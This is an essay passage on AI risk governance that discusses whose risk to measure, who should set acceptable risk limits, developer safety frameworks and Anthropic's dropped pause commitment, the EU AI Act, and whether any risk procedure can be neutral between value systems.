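An average can hide a group at much higher risk than everyone else. Suppose the triage tool misranks 25 of 100,000 patients, or one in 4,000. If 15 of those 25 are among the 5,000 patients over 80, the error rate for that group is about one in 333, compared with one in 9,500 for everyone else. A hospital board that sees only the overall figure has no reason to worry about the over-80s. Checking every age group against a limit of one in 1,000 would reveal the problem.

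Whoever sets a per-person limit has to choose whose risk to measure. According to Adler, the EPA looks at the people most exposed to a waste site. For some cancer-causing food additives, the FDA uses someone who eats more of the additive than 90% of consumers do, so the heaviest eaters may face a higher risk than the limit allows. As Adler quotes it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactor accidents refers to the "average individual" living near the plant, so the risk to some residents could exceed it.

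An assessor could report the total, the risk to the worst-off group and the chance of many deaths at once. This would be better than reporting only one of them, but it would not resolve cases where they conflict. Suppose a developer can make only one of two repairs. The first would remove a 1 in 100 yearly risk of death for 200 patients with a rare illness, preventing two deaths a year. The second would halve a one-in-a-million yearly risk for a billion users, preventing 500 deaths a year.

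A rule that puts the highest individual risk first favours the 200 patients. So does a strict form of contractualism, because each of them would gain 20,000 times as much safety as any other user. Most people would probably still choose to prevent 500 deaths. If the second repair prevented only three deaths among the billion users, many of them would switch to helping the 200. They would disagree about where to draw the line between three and 500, but a developer that measures only totals, or only the highest individual risk, has already made that decision by choosing what to measure.

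## Who sets the level of acceptable risk?

Once the measure is chosen, someone must still decide how much of it is acceptable. NIST leaves that decision to the organisation using its framework, so the hospital's board decides how many misrankings to tolerate from the triage tool. The board is responsible for the hospital's budget and waiting times, and it hopes the tool will improve both. The patients whose heart attacks the tool may miss have no part in the decision.

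### Deciding, benefiting and being exposed

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson separates three roles in any risky activity: deciding on it, benefiting from it and being exposed to its dangers. A mountaineer has all three. When different people hold these roles, Hansson and Hélène Hermansson suggest asking whether the people exposed share in the benefit, whether they know about the danger and had a say in the decision, and whether the decision-maker benefits from their exposure. Patients benefit from the triage tool if they wait less, but most will not know that software ranked them, and the hospital gains by using it.

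A general-purpose AI model can further separate the people who bear a risk from those who decide to take it and profit from it. The model's developer decides to release it and earns the revenue. If a terrorist uses it to make a pathogen, the victims may include people who never used the model and have never heard of the company.

Asking for consent, as surgeons do, is only a partial remedy. A woman with chest pain cannot be expected to study error rates, and nobody can opt out of an epidemic. Requiring consent from everyone a technology might endanger would also let any one person veto a road or a power station. Hansson argues that people may expose someone to a risk without individual consent if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, people tolerate the danger from other people's cars partly because they travel by car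 themselves and the same speed limits bind everyone. The arrangement would be much harder to defend if each driver chose their own speed limit.

### The case for delegation

There are good reasons to let organisations set their own risk tolerance. Staff know local facts that a national rule would miss. One misranking in 4,000 is alarming if nobody checks on waiting patients for two hours, but less so if a nurse checks every ten minutes. A framework meant for both banks and hospitals could hardly use one figure for both.

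There is also no agreed public standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of official limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people, in which the permitted probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. British safety officials judged one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss officials judged one in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. The different activities may explain some of the gap, but an AI framework that picked any figure in this range would conflict with at least one of these official limits.

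These points support letting an organisation adapt a limit to its circumstances, but they give less support to letting it choose the limit alone when other people bear the harm. The staff know most about how likely an error is and how quickly someone would catch it, and they could report this to whoever sets the limit. In aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and manufacturers work out how to comply. The lack of a public standard for AI is a reason to start debating one, as Koessler and colleagues also conclude.

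### Three trade-offs in setting a limit

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that any company or regulator has to make when setting a limit on acceptable risk. One is how much harm to accept for a given benefit. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's benefit to society per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and then applied that ratio to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue also goes to the company, whereas the harm may fall on anyone.

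Another trade-off is between safety and cost. Regulators often set an upper and a lower limit on risk. For nuclear plants in Britain, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators are commonly required to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the gain, so they cannot refuse a repair merely because it costs slightly more than it is worth.

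The remaining trade-off is how to treat uncertainty. It depends on how bad false alarms are compared with missed dangers, as it did for the two assessors who disagreed about a 5% probability. Koessler and colleagues favour a larger safety margin where the harm is worse and harder to reverse. Some regulators also set stricter limits for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely, so the rule includes the aversion to disasters that ranking by expected loss leaves out.

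A risk limit fixed in advance stops a company from waiting to see the result and then deciding that it is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want limits to inform decisions without determining them. They think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limits, but that companies should set them until regulators act.

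### What safeguards reveal

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that AI developers "implicitly define their risk tolerance through their choice of mitigation measures", in a way that most outsiders cannot interpret. Their framework links what a model can do, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains, so fixing any two of these determines the third.

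Suppose criminals try 1,000 times a year to use a model to attack a power grid, and each attempt that gets past the safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a blackout. If the safeguards stop 90% of attempts, 100 get through, and the chance of at least one blackout in a year is about 10%. If they stop 99%, the chance is about 1%. A developer that releases the model with the weaker safeguards has imposed a 10% risk, even if it never wrote that figure down.

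The developer was not necessarily willing to accept 10%. It may have believed that only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, and so thought it was accepting 0.1%. Nobody can tell from the safeguards alone whether a company is reckless or over-optimistic. This is a good reason for developers to state their tolerance openly and consult the public about it, as Campos and colleagues propose, until regulators set one through a democratic process.

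### The wording of current rules

Developers have published a lot about safety but little about how much risk they accept, and California's SB 53 does not set an acceptable probability. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the newest from early 2025. None stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. The table compares the test in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with the one in *Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in December 2026, and with three other texts.

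| Text | Test | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards "will keep risks below acceptable levels" | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | The argument that the model is safe is "adequate" | The "appropriate corporate governance body" |
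| Meta, February 2025 | Approaches "adequately mitigate any significant risks that we identify" | Meta |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" | Usually the company that provides the system |

"Acceptable", "adequate" and "justified" do not specify how much risk is allowed. Anthropic's 2026 text also recommends that developers whose models can help make known biological weapons show that small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". One reader might take "significantly" to mean 1% more likely and another 50%. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests or safeguards will be enough.

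Developers mostly use capability thresholds rather than limits on risk. These thresholds are levels of ability that trigger safeguards or a halt. Ziosi and colleagues point out that they reflect what a model could help someone do but often neglect outside conditions, such as how many people are trying to do it. The risk can therefore grow while the threshold stays the same.

Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numerical risk estimates, even rough ones, so that outsiders can criticise the estimates. They belong to MIRI, which expects disaster if anyone builds superhuman AI, and they suspect that honest estimates would make continued development look indefensible. A company could reply that a figure nobody can verify would only look precise. It would be fair not to rely on such a figure alone, but the company is making the decision anyway, so this is a poor reason to keep the figure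 private.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to the most advanced models, goes further than most company frameworks. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it requires developers to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin must allow for a model improving after its assessment, tests failing to bring out its full abilities, and users getting round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left such margins out. The code still lets each company propose its own criteria.

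### "As far as possible"

The first draft of the AI Act seemed to take the decision away from companies by requiring them to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that such a strict rule would have been unworkable and would have encouraged companies to hide their decisions.

Their evidence comes from medical devices, where the European Commission had insisted on the same standard and ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew "where to stop reducing risk". Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" safety measures as proof that a company had done everything possible.

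Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required reasonable risk reduction and allowed companies to weigh costs against benefits openly. The idea comes partly from negligence law, which requires people to take the precautions a reasonable person would take. But "reasonable" is as open to interpretation as "acceptable", and under the Act most companies certify their own systems. So Fraser and Bello y Villarino also ask for detailed guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. Without these, their proposal would make companies' reasoning easier to see, but companies would still decide how much risk to accept.

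The final Act requires companies to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", but it covers only risks they can reasonably address that way. This compromise leaves companies some room to decide what is reasonable.

The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a different objection, that the Act treats an AI system as trustworthy once its risks are acceptable. According to Levy and Perl's summary in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), the three scholars argue that trustworthiness also requires legitimate institutions. A patient might agree that one misranking in 10,000 is a sensible limit and still not trust a hospital that chose the limit in private, ran its own tests of the tool and could change the limit or the tool without telling anyone.

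### Anthropic's pause commitment

A company that sets its own limit can also change it. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The company dropped this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company concedes that this has not yet happened. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The Centre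 for the Governance of AI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, but turned some of its more demanding future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. On this view, the commitment was meant to stop Anthropic from giving in to pressure from competitors, so that pressure cannot excuse dropping it.

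Whether a pause would make the world safer depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and two careless rivals add 3 points each, for a total of about 7. If the careful developer stops and the rivals carry on unchanged, the total falls to 6. If the rivals become more careless without a safer competitor to match, and add 4 points each, the total rises to 8. Anthropic's argument depends on something like the second response. Anthropic may be right, but it has presented this response as a likely danger rather than something anyone has observed.

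Every developer can also make the same argument about the others. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies might each behave recklessly because they expected their competitors to. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline. If each company compares its model with its rivals' latest, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps rising. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust, neither of them elected by the public, must approve the risk report.

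On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly, without investors punishing it. But a six-week delay is weak evidence of what a long pause would do. Anthropic also chose both the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it.

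Amodei still considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws to stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Anthropic's policy likewise suggests that third parties should decide which safety arguments are adequate. The company and its critics disagree about what a developer should do in the meantime, but Anthropic does not defend delegation as the best permanent arrangement.

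### What the public accepts

If companies should not set the limit, a regulator might look at what people already tolerate in everyday activities such as driving, as some have done. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times as large when they choose them as when someone else imposes them. If that is roughly right, a limit based on driving or skiing would be far too lenient for a triage tool that patients did not choose.

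Researchers can also ask people directly. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025 for *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), with quotas for age, gender and education. Participants read a story in which a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI system for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI system mediates without a human judge. They then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the benefits of each use outweighed the risks.

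The average rating was 3.29 for advice and 3.28 for mediation, slightly above the midpoint of 3, and answers varied widely. Participants rated the two uses almost identically, although the AI Act classifies mediation as high-risk and advice as not. People who thought AI systems were fair were more accepting of both uses, while their opinion of the German courts made no clear difference. In their written answers, some participants rejected AI mediation because it lacked human judgement, and others would accept AI only with lawyers overseeing it.

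The study shows that ordinary people can weigh such trade-offs and that they raise concerns an error rate would leave out. But it does not establish a limit on acceptable error, because nobody asked participants how many wrong judgments they would tolerate, and an average just above the midpoint does not show what share of them were in favour. The story also concerned a rental dispute, and people might answer quite differently about a criminal trial, or if they had just lost a case.

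### Fixing a failure rate in public

Levy and Perl propose a procedure in which a public authority must set and publish the highest acceptable failure rate, which they call δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work before testing begins. Testers then estimate the system's failure rate from a sample and calculate an upper bound on it. The system gets its certificate if the bound is no higher than δ. The developer cannot choose δ or adjust it after seeing the results.

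They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for getting around. They want public deliberation to set δ and affected people to be able to contest it, but they don't specify how the deliberation should work. In their own example, an automatic braking system for cars, they borrow aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. This is a reasonable way to illustrate the method, but it skips the deliberation the method depends on.

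Testing also limits which values of δ are practical. Suppose the authority allows the triage tool one serious misranking in 10,000 patients and wants 99% confidence. If the testers find no errors, they need about 46,000 randomly chosen cases. Hoeffding's inequality, the more general formula that Levy and Perl use, would require about 230 million. For a limit of one failure in a billion, it would require more than two quintillion. An authority might therefore have to choose a limit that testers can check, even if the public would prefer a stricter one.

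Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or conditions outside the tested range. It would still be better than letting a company decide whether its own risks are acceptable, because anyone could see the limit and repeat the test.

### What a majority's tolerance justifies

Suppose the hospital's region holds a vote, and 70% of residents accept a limit of one serious misranking in 4,000 patients. This would settle part of the question. The hospital needs a limit, but people disagree about it and several figures are defensible. A vote lets residents choose one without anyone having to show that it is correct. It also includes the people exposed to the danger, whom the board left out of its decision, and residents can vote differently next time.

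The vote cannot make an estimate true. If the tool really misranks one patient in 400, it has broken the limit even if most residents support it. The residents also cannot consent for people outside the region, which matters much more for an AI model used worldwide. A majority cannot waive someone else's rights either, so a court could still forbid the tool if it reads psychiatric histories unnecessarily.

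The vote justifies the limit best if the voters share the danger fairly evenly, as drivers roughly do on the roads. But the triage tool can meet this limit overall and still misrank patients over 80 far more often than everyone else. These patients are a small minority, so they could all vote against the tool and still lose. The majority would then be in much the same position as the hospital board, because it would be accepting a danger that falls mainly on other people in return for shorter waits. A separate limit for the over-80s would protect them better than a second vote.

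## Can any procedure be neutral between value systems?

A hospital board, a regulator or a majority of voters could set the limit on misrankings, and each would probably favour some people's values over others'. One might hope that a better procedure would favour nobody's. The following argument concludes that no procedure could:

1. For any proposed option, a risk procedure either settles whether it may go ahead or leaves this open.
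2. To settle it, the procedure must treat some outcomes as worse than others, and so take a position that some value systems reject.
3. If the procedure leaves it open, the people who apply the procedure must decide, and they will use their own values.
4. Either way, somebody's contested values determine whether the option goes ahead.

The same procedure can set some value judgements and leave others to its users. NIST advises a halt when risks are catastrophic, but otherwise lets organisations choose their own tolerance. The claims about what happens in each case need more testing.

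### Deciding without taking sides

A procedure can sometimes settle a question without taking a contested position. Suppose a hospital rules out a triage tool only if every value system rejects it. It would rule out a tool that costs more than its rival, works more slowly, leaks more records and makes more errors with every age group, and nobody would have grounds to complain.

This rule settles little, because vendors seldom offer tools that are worse in every respect. Suppose the hospital has ten proposals. Everyone rejects one, everyone accepts two, and people disagree about the other seven. Nine go ahead if the hospital blocks only what everyone rejects, but just two go ahead if it allows only what everyone accepts. Both rules rely on unanimity, but the first suits people who want new technology and the second suits people who fear it. Someone also has to decide which value systems count,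 since one committee member who enjoys danger could otherwise stop the hospital from ruling out anything.

A lottery can pick between two tools without ranking them. De Vries (2020), who rejects most attempts to make states neutral by balancing the help they give, accepts lotteries under limited conditions. But somebody still decides which tools go into the draw, and a person who thinks one of them violates patients' rights will not see a 50% chance of buying it as neutral.

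A defender of procedures could also say that leaving a question open is neutral, just as a ballot paper favours no candidate even though the election result depends on the voters' values. This is a fair defence of a document that really is blank, but risk forms rarely are, because boxes for likelihood and severity already suit some concerns better than others. And a publisher who leaves the risk tolerance to the hospital board lets the board's values decide, whether or not the publisher shares them.

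The argument therefore holds for the seven disputed proposals but not for the other three. And it is only about what decides the result, so a procedure might still be neutral in some narrower sense.

### What political philosophers have tried

Political philosophers have long debated whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Their work covers neutrality of justification, of content and of effect.

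John Rawls defended a form of neutrality of justification. According to Rudisill's *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, Rawls called a procedure neutral if people can justify it without appealing to any values, or by appealing only to values that everyone affected shares. He hoped that citizens with different religions and philosophies would all accept political values such as tolerance and equality, each for their own reasons. He called this an "overlapping consensus".

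Rudisill objects that some people fall outside Rawls's overlapping consensus. One example is the followers of a strict Calvinist doctrine, described by John Stuart Mill, that all human good lies in obeying God. If they also think that everyone must obey, they have no reason to accept a state that accommodates heathens. Rawls knew this and did not think it a problem for his theory, which was meant for people with reasonable views. But it means his justification is neutral only between people who already accept many of its premises.

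Charles Larmore, another defender of neutrality, says so openly. Young (2002) explains in *Illusions of Difference?* that Larmore wants political principles to be neutral about the good life but not about morality, because they rest on a duty of equal respect. When people disagree, he thinks they should fall back on the beliefs they still share, and either settle the question from there or bypass it. The hospital's committee could try this. Its members may all agree that someone should test the tool on elderly patients, but their shared beliefs are much less likely to determine how much privacy to give up for a shorter wait.

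Neutrality of effect is even harder to achieve. Joseph Raz understood neutrality as helping or hindering each side equally, and *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) sets out Raz's reasons for thinking it an illusion. One is that whether an act counts as neutral depends on the baseline it is compared with. Uruguay had no dealings with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, but suppose it could have supplied a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Staying out helped neither side compared with what Uruguay had been doing, but it hurt the country that lacked the commodity compared with what Uruguay could have done. Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to the other.

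The same difficulty affects the triage tool. If the tool would prevent 15 serious errors a year, a hospital that refuses it either harms nobody or causes those errors, depending on the baseline.

Equal effects may not be desirable. Iwasa imagines three people who want −4, 1 and 6 units of something. No amount is equally far from all three wishes. The state could disappoint everyone almost equally by supplying 1,000 units, but nobody wants that. Neutrality can also be unfair. In an example Raz takes from Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to take sides in a quarrel. If he stays out of it, or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins.

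In *Liberal Neutrality*, Alan Patten proposes judging neutrality by the policy itself instead of its justification or effects. A state shows "neutrality of treatment" when its policies accommodate rival ideas of the good life equally. For example, suppose a town lets any group book a public field for team sports. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers may never have enough players for a game. The rule still treats them equally, since both groups have the same right to the field. Taxing the goods one way of life needs at 15% and those its rival needs at 25% would treat the two unequally, even if nobody meant to favour either and neither lost followers.

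This is close to neutrality of content, which a risk process could partly achieve. The hospital could give every affected group the same right to add a line to the assessment form and to demand a review. Patients over 80 might still lose most reviews, as the cricketers lose their game, but the form would not have excluded them.

Patten bases his case for neutral treatment on fairness, since people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they hold. He calls neutrality a "downstream" value because it follows from fairness, and he does not claim that his case for it is itself neutral. He can therefore defend neutrality while agreeing with the complaint, which Iwasa takes from Michael Perry, that nobody can give a neutral justification for neutral politics. But he has to accept that neutrality sometimes gives way to other values, and that the state owes no neutrality to people who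 want to deny others this fair opportunity.

### What four people must translate or give up

Suppose a health authority wants every emergency department in its region to use the triage tool, including a clinic that an Indigenous community runs for itself. The authority asks four people to help with a standard risk assessment.

One of them wants the greatest total welfare. She has the least to translate, because deaths, pain and waiting times fit easily into the form. But a risk tolerance makes little sense to her, because she would reject a one-in-a-million risk that brought no benefit and accept a one-in-a-hundred risk that brought enough. She can't decide from a form built on the EU's definition of risk, which leaves out benefits.

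Another person believes that some rights are inviolable. The form requires him to enter a violation as an impact with a severity, which implies that enough shorter waits could outweigh it. He could ask the authority to check for violations before anyone calculates a score. This would respect his view when a violation is certain, but usually it is only possible. Very little software would pass if a 1% chance of misusing someone's psychiatric history were enough to block it, but allowing that chance would mean accepting some risk of a violation.

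The precautionary thinker objects to entering a likelihood when nobody has good evidence for one. She could keep her view if the authority treated missing evidence as a reason to wait. But the woman who wants the greatest welfare would then object that nurses misjudge patients in the meantime.

The community's representative has the most to give up. The authority can invite him as a stakeholder, listen to his objection and record it as "loss of community trust: likely, moderate". But he claims that the decision belongs to the community, and a severity rating cannot express that. To respect that claim, the authority would have to let the clinic decide for itself before the assessment began. Members of the community who want the tool might object, since they would lose it because of other people's choice.

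Each of the four could use some version of the process, but the changes they want conflict. An advance check for violations, a rule about waiting and a local veto would all block tools that the welfare maximiser thinks would save lives. She also has to do much less translation than the others to use the standard form. That counts against neutrality of effect, though it does not mean that she will always get her way.

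### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

The authority might look instead for a neutral way to combine the four people's views. An obvious plan is to merge everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities, merge everyone's values into one set of utilities, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, studied procedures that meet these conditions:

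- The group chooses by maximising expected utility.
- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on its members' utilities.
- If all the members hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if every member prefers another one that is available. (Economists call this the Pareto condition.)

They proved that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs can meet all of these, meaning that the group's probabilities must always be those of one particular member, whatever the others think. The procedure has to work for any beliefs and values members might have, so a group that happens to agree about the facts may never notice the problem.

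A committee of two shows how the conflict arises. One member speaks for elderly patients and the other for children. The tool will favour one of these groups, but nobody knows which. In state S it favours the elderly. Each year the favoured group will have one death fewer than now, and the other group will have three more. The elderly patients' member gives S a 90% chance, while the children's member gives it 10%. If each counts only deaths in their own group, the expected gains from deploying the tool are

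elderly: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6

children: 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6

Both members want to deploy the tool. But suppose the committee averages their beliefs, which gives S a 50% chance, and adds up their payoffs. The total is 1 − 3 = −2 in S and −3 + 1 = −2 otherwise, so the expected total is −2. Under this procedure, the committee would reject the tool even though both members want it.

Averaging the members' beliefs differently would not change the result, since the total is −2 whatever the probability of S. Even if the committee adopted the 90% estimate of the member for elderly patients, it would approve the tool only if it also counted an elderly patient's death as more than 4.3 times as bad as a child's. To approve the tool, as both members want, the committee has to side with one of them about the facts and also favour that member's patients.

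The problem does not depend on the exact conditions. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a later theorem in which one member dictates either the group's probabilities or its utilities. The conflict disappears if everyone starts with the same probabilities, but looser agreement may not be enough. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves a similar impossibility, under a modified Pareto condition, for people who share a range of probabilities.

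### Spurious unanimity

Philippe Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) argues that a group need not respect a unanimous preference when its members hold it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor, traditional country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and customs to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience without threatening it. Mongin calls their unanimity "spurious" and says it gives an international organisation no reason to pay for the bridge.

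He argues that a bare preference is not a reason. Someone who decides for a group must look at why its members prefer what they do, and here their reasons contradict each other. Their agreement therefore does not support the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

Mongin's reply is convincing for the committee of two. At least one member is badly wrong about the tool, and deploying it would cause two extra deaths a year whichever member is wrong. But people who make a deal often disagree about the future. When one investor sells shares because she expects the price to fall and another buys them because he expects it to rise, few people think a government should ignore their agreement. The committee's case differs mainly because its members are deciding for patients who have not agreed to anything. As Metschl observes, members may also insist on their shared choice even when they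 know their reasons differ. Anyone who overrules them is putting sound reasons above people's actual choices, which is also a contested value judgement.

Others have tried to repair the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to options whose probabilities everybody agrees on, and show that a group can then average both beliefs and values. They compare spurious agreement to a duel that two gentlemen both want because each is 90% sure of winning. Isaac Levi would respect a shared preference only if each person would still hold it using the others' probabilities. With her colleague's 10%, the member representing elderly patients would get an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.6, so her support for the tool fails this test.

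These repairs still leave a choice of averaging rule. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group which also updates its beliefs rationally as evidence arrives must combine its members' beliefs geometrically, by multiplying instead of adding. Suppose one expert gives a disaster a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. Ordinary averaging produces about 5%, and geometric averaging about 1%. Dietrich has a good technical reason for geometric averaging, but a committee unaware of it could pick whichever rule gave the answer it preferred.

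Even complete agreement about a probability can mislead. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, but it could also happen with software. Suppose two inspectors each check half of the triage tool's code. Each half has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and the tool is dangerous only if both do. Each inspector finds a fault and, not knowing the other's result, reports a 10% chance of danger. Averaging their reports gives 10%. But an inspector who had found nothing would have reported zero, so a careful manager can work out that both halves are faulty and the tool is certainly dangerous. The inspectors would have realised this themselves if they had shared their findings.

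### Facts for experts, values for officials

Hylland and Zeckhauser's condition that beliefs and values stay apart resembles a division of labour that many governments favour. Experts establish the facts, and officials supply the values. Its best-known statement is *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the National Research Council. Congress had asked whether agencies should separate the analysis of risks from policy decisions. The committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between the two, but did not recommend moving the analysis to a separate agency.

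The chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* divides risk assessment into four steps. Scientists find out whether a chemical can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, and how much of the chemical people encounter. They then combine the results to estimate how many people it will affect. Managing the risk comes afterwards and "necessarily requires the use of value judgments", for example about whether the risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable.

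The committee found that the scientific part involved judgement, because assessors often had to choose between several scientifically plausible assumptions. The largest animal study on record used 24,000 animals to find the dose that raised cancer rates by 1%, but regulators often worried about risks as small as 1 in 100,000. To estimate these risks, assessors had to extend a curve far below any tested dose. Several curves fitted the same data well but diverged widely at low doses.

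Suppose a chemical causes cancer in 1% of people at the tested dose, and 200 million people receive a thousandth of that dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, 2,000 of them will get cancer. If it falls with the square of the dose, two will. If there is a safe threshold above their dose, nobody will. If an official receives only one of these figures, whoever chose it has already made most of the decision before the official applies any values.

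Critics have focused on this weakness. The pathologists in Heather Douglas's example were on the scientific side of the line when they disagreed about rats' livers, but inductive risk gave their choices moral consequences. What Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade" is also easier when the law treats assessment as purely technical. As a remedy, the 1983 committee proposed common guidelines on which assumptions to use. These would make assessments more consistent and the choices easier to see, but whoever wrote the guidelines would still have to make those choices.

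In *Understanding Risk* (1996), another National Research Council committee revised the plan. It recommended that scientists, officials and the people affected work together from the start, including on defining the problem, and alternate between analysis and discussion. Officials would learn that the estimate could be 2,000 or two early enough to ask why. Residents might point out that the assessors had assumed everyone drinks the same amount of water.

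The theorem helps to explain another advantage of this approach. The committee of two could agree on a harmful tool because its members never compared their evidence. If they examined the test results together and both concluded that the tool favoured the elderly, the children's member would oppose it, ending the false agreement. They would then have a real conflict of values, which is harder to settle but at least concerns the right question.

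Discussion is slow, however, and articulate or well-paid participants may dominate it. The older plan also has a principle worth keeping, which is that a minister who dislikes the number of tumours in a study should not be able to have it changed. The 1996 approach can preserve this protection if participants choose the questions and assumptions together but let scientists report what they find.

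### More neutral, or fairer

People can often tell which of two procedures is more neutral without measuring how neutral either one is. Raz held that a state cannot come close to neutrality, which may be true if neutrality means equal effects. Suppose the hospital's form has one line, for the total number of patients harmed, and the staff add another for errors among the over-80s. The new form is more neutral in content, because everyone who could record their concern before still can, and now the over-80s' representatives can too. If the staff had replaced the total instead, one group would have gained and another would have lost, and there would be no neutral way to say which form was better.

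More lines will not settle every dispute, since the board must still decide what to do when the total falls but errors among the over-80s rise. Neutrality also does not have to cover every view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* discusses a restricted principle, under which a state that promotes good ways of life should be neutral only between those that reason cannot rank. A hospital could similarly stay neutral between patients who care most about privacy and those who care most about speed, while ignoring a vendor who thinks elderly patients matter less. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable and may decide badly, but few people would want a process that gave the vendor's view equal weight.

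A shared procedure can also be fair without being neutral. The father in Montefiore's example might do better to hear both children and stop the older one from winning by force. People accept court rulings they dislike partly because the judge heard both sides, gave reasons and would have applied the same rule to their opponent. A risk process could include the same practices. These depend on treating people as equals, so a person who rejects equality will correctly find the process biased.

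However, fairness is also contested. De Vries argues that attempts to balance the state's help between ways of life fail to respect citizens' moral equality, the value that defenders of fair treatment usually start from. An appeal to fairness therefore does not end the argument about values, though it is a better answer to those who lose out than "the form required it".

Even if every procedure contains values, it can still be better or worse than another, contrary to what some critics conclude. For example, a scoring rule that gives a rare catastrophe the same score as no risk at all serves hardly anyone's values. A limit chosen by the only people who profit from the risk is worse than one that the people exposed to it can challenge, even though both contain a judgement about how much harm to accept.

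Showing that NIST's text favours privacy, or that the White House's revision favours free speech, does not show that either is mistaken. A critic still has to explain what is wrong with the favoured value, or why the people who chose it had no right to choose for everyone else.

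## How can hidden value choices be found and tested?

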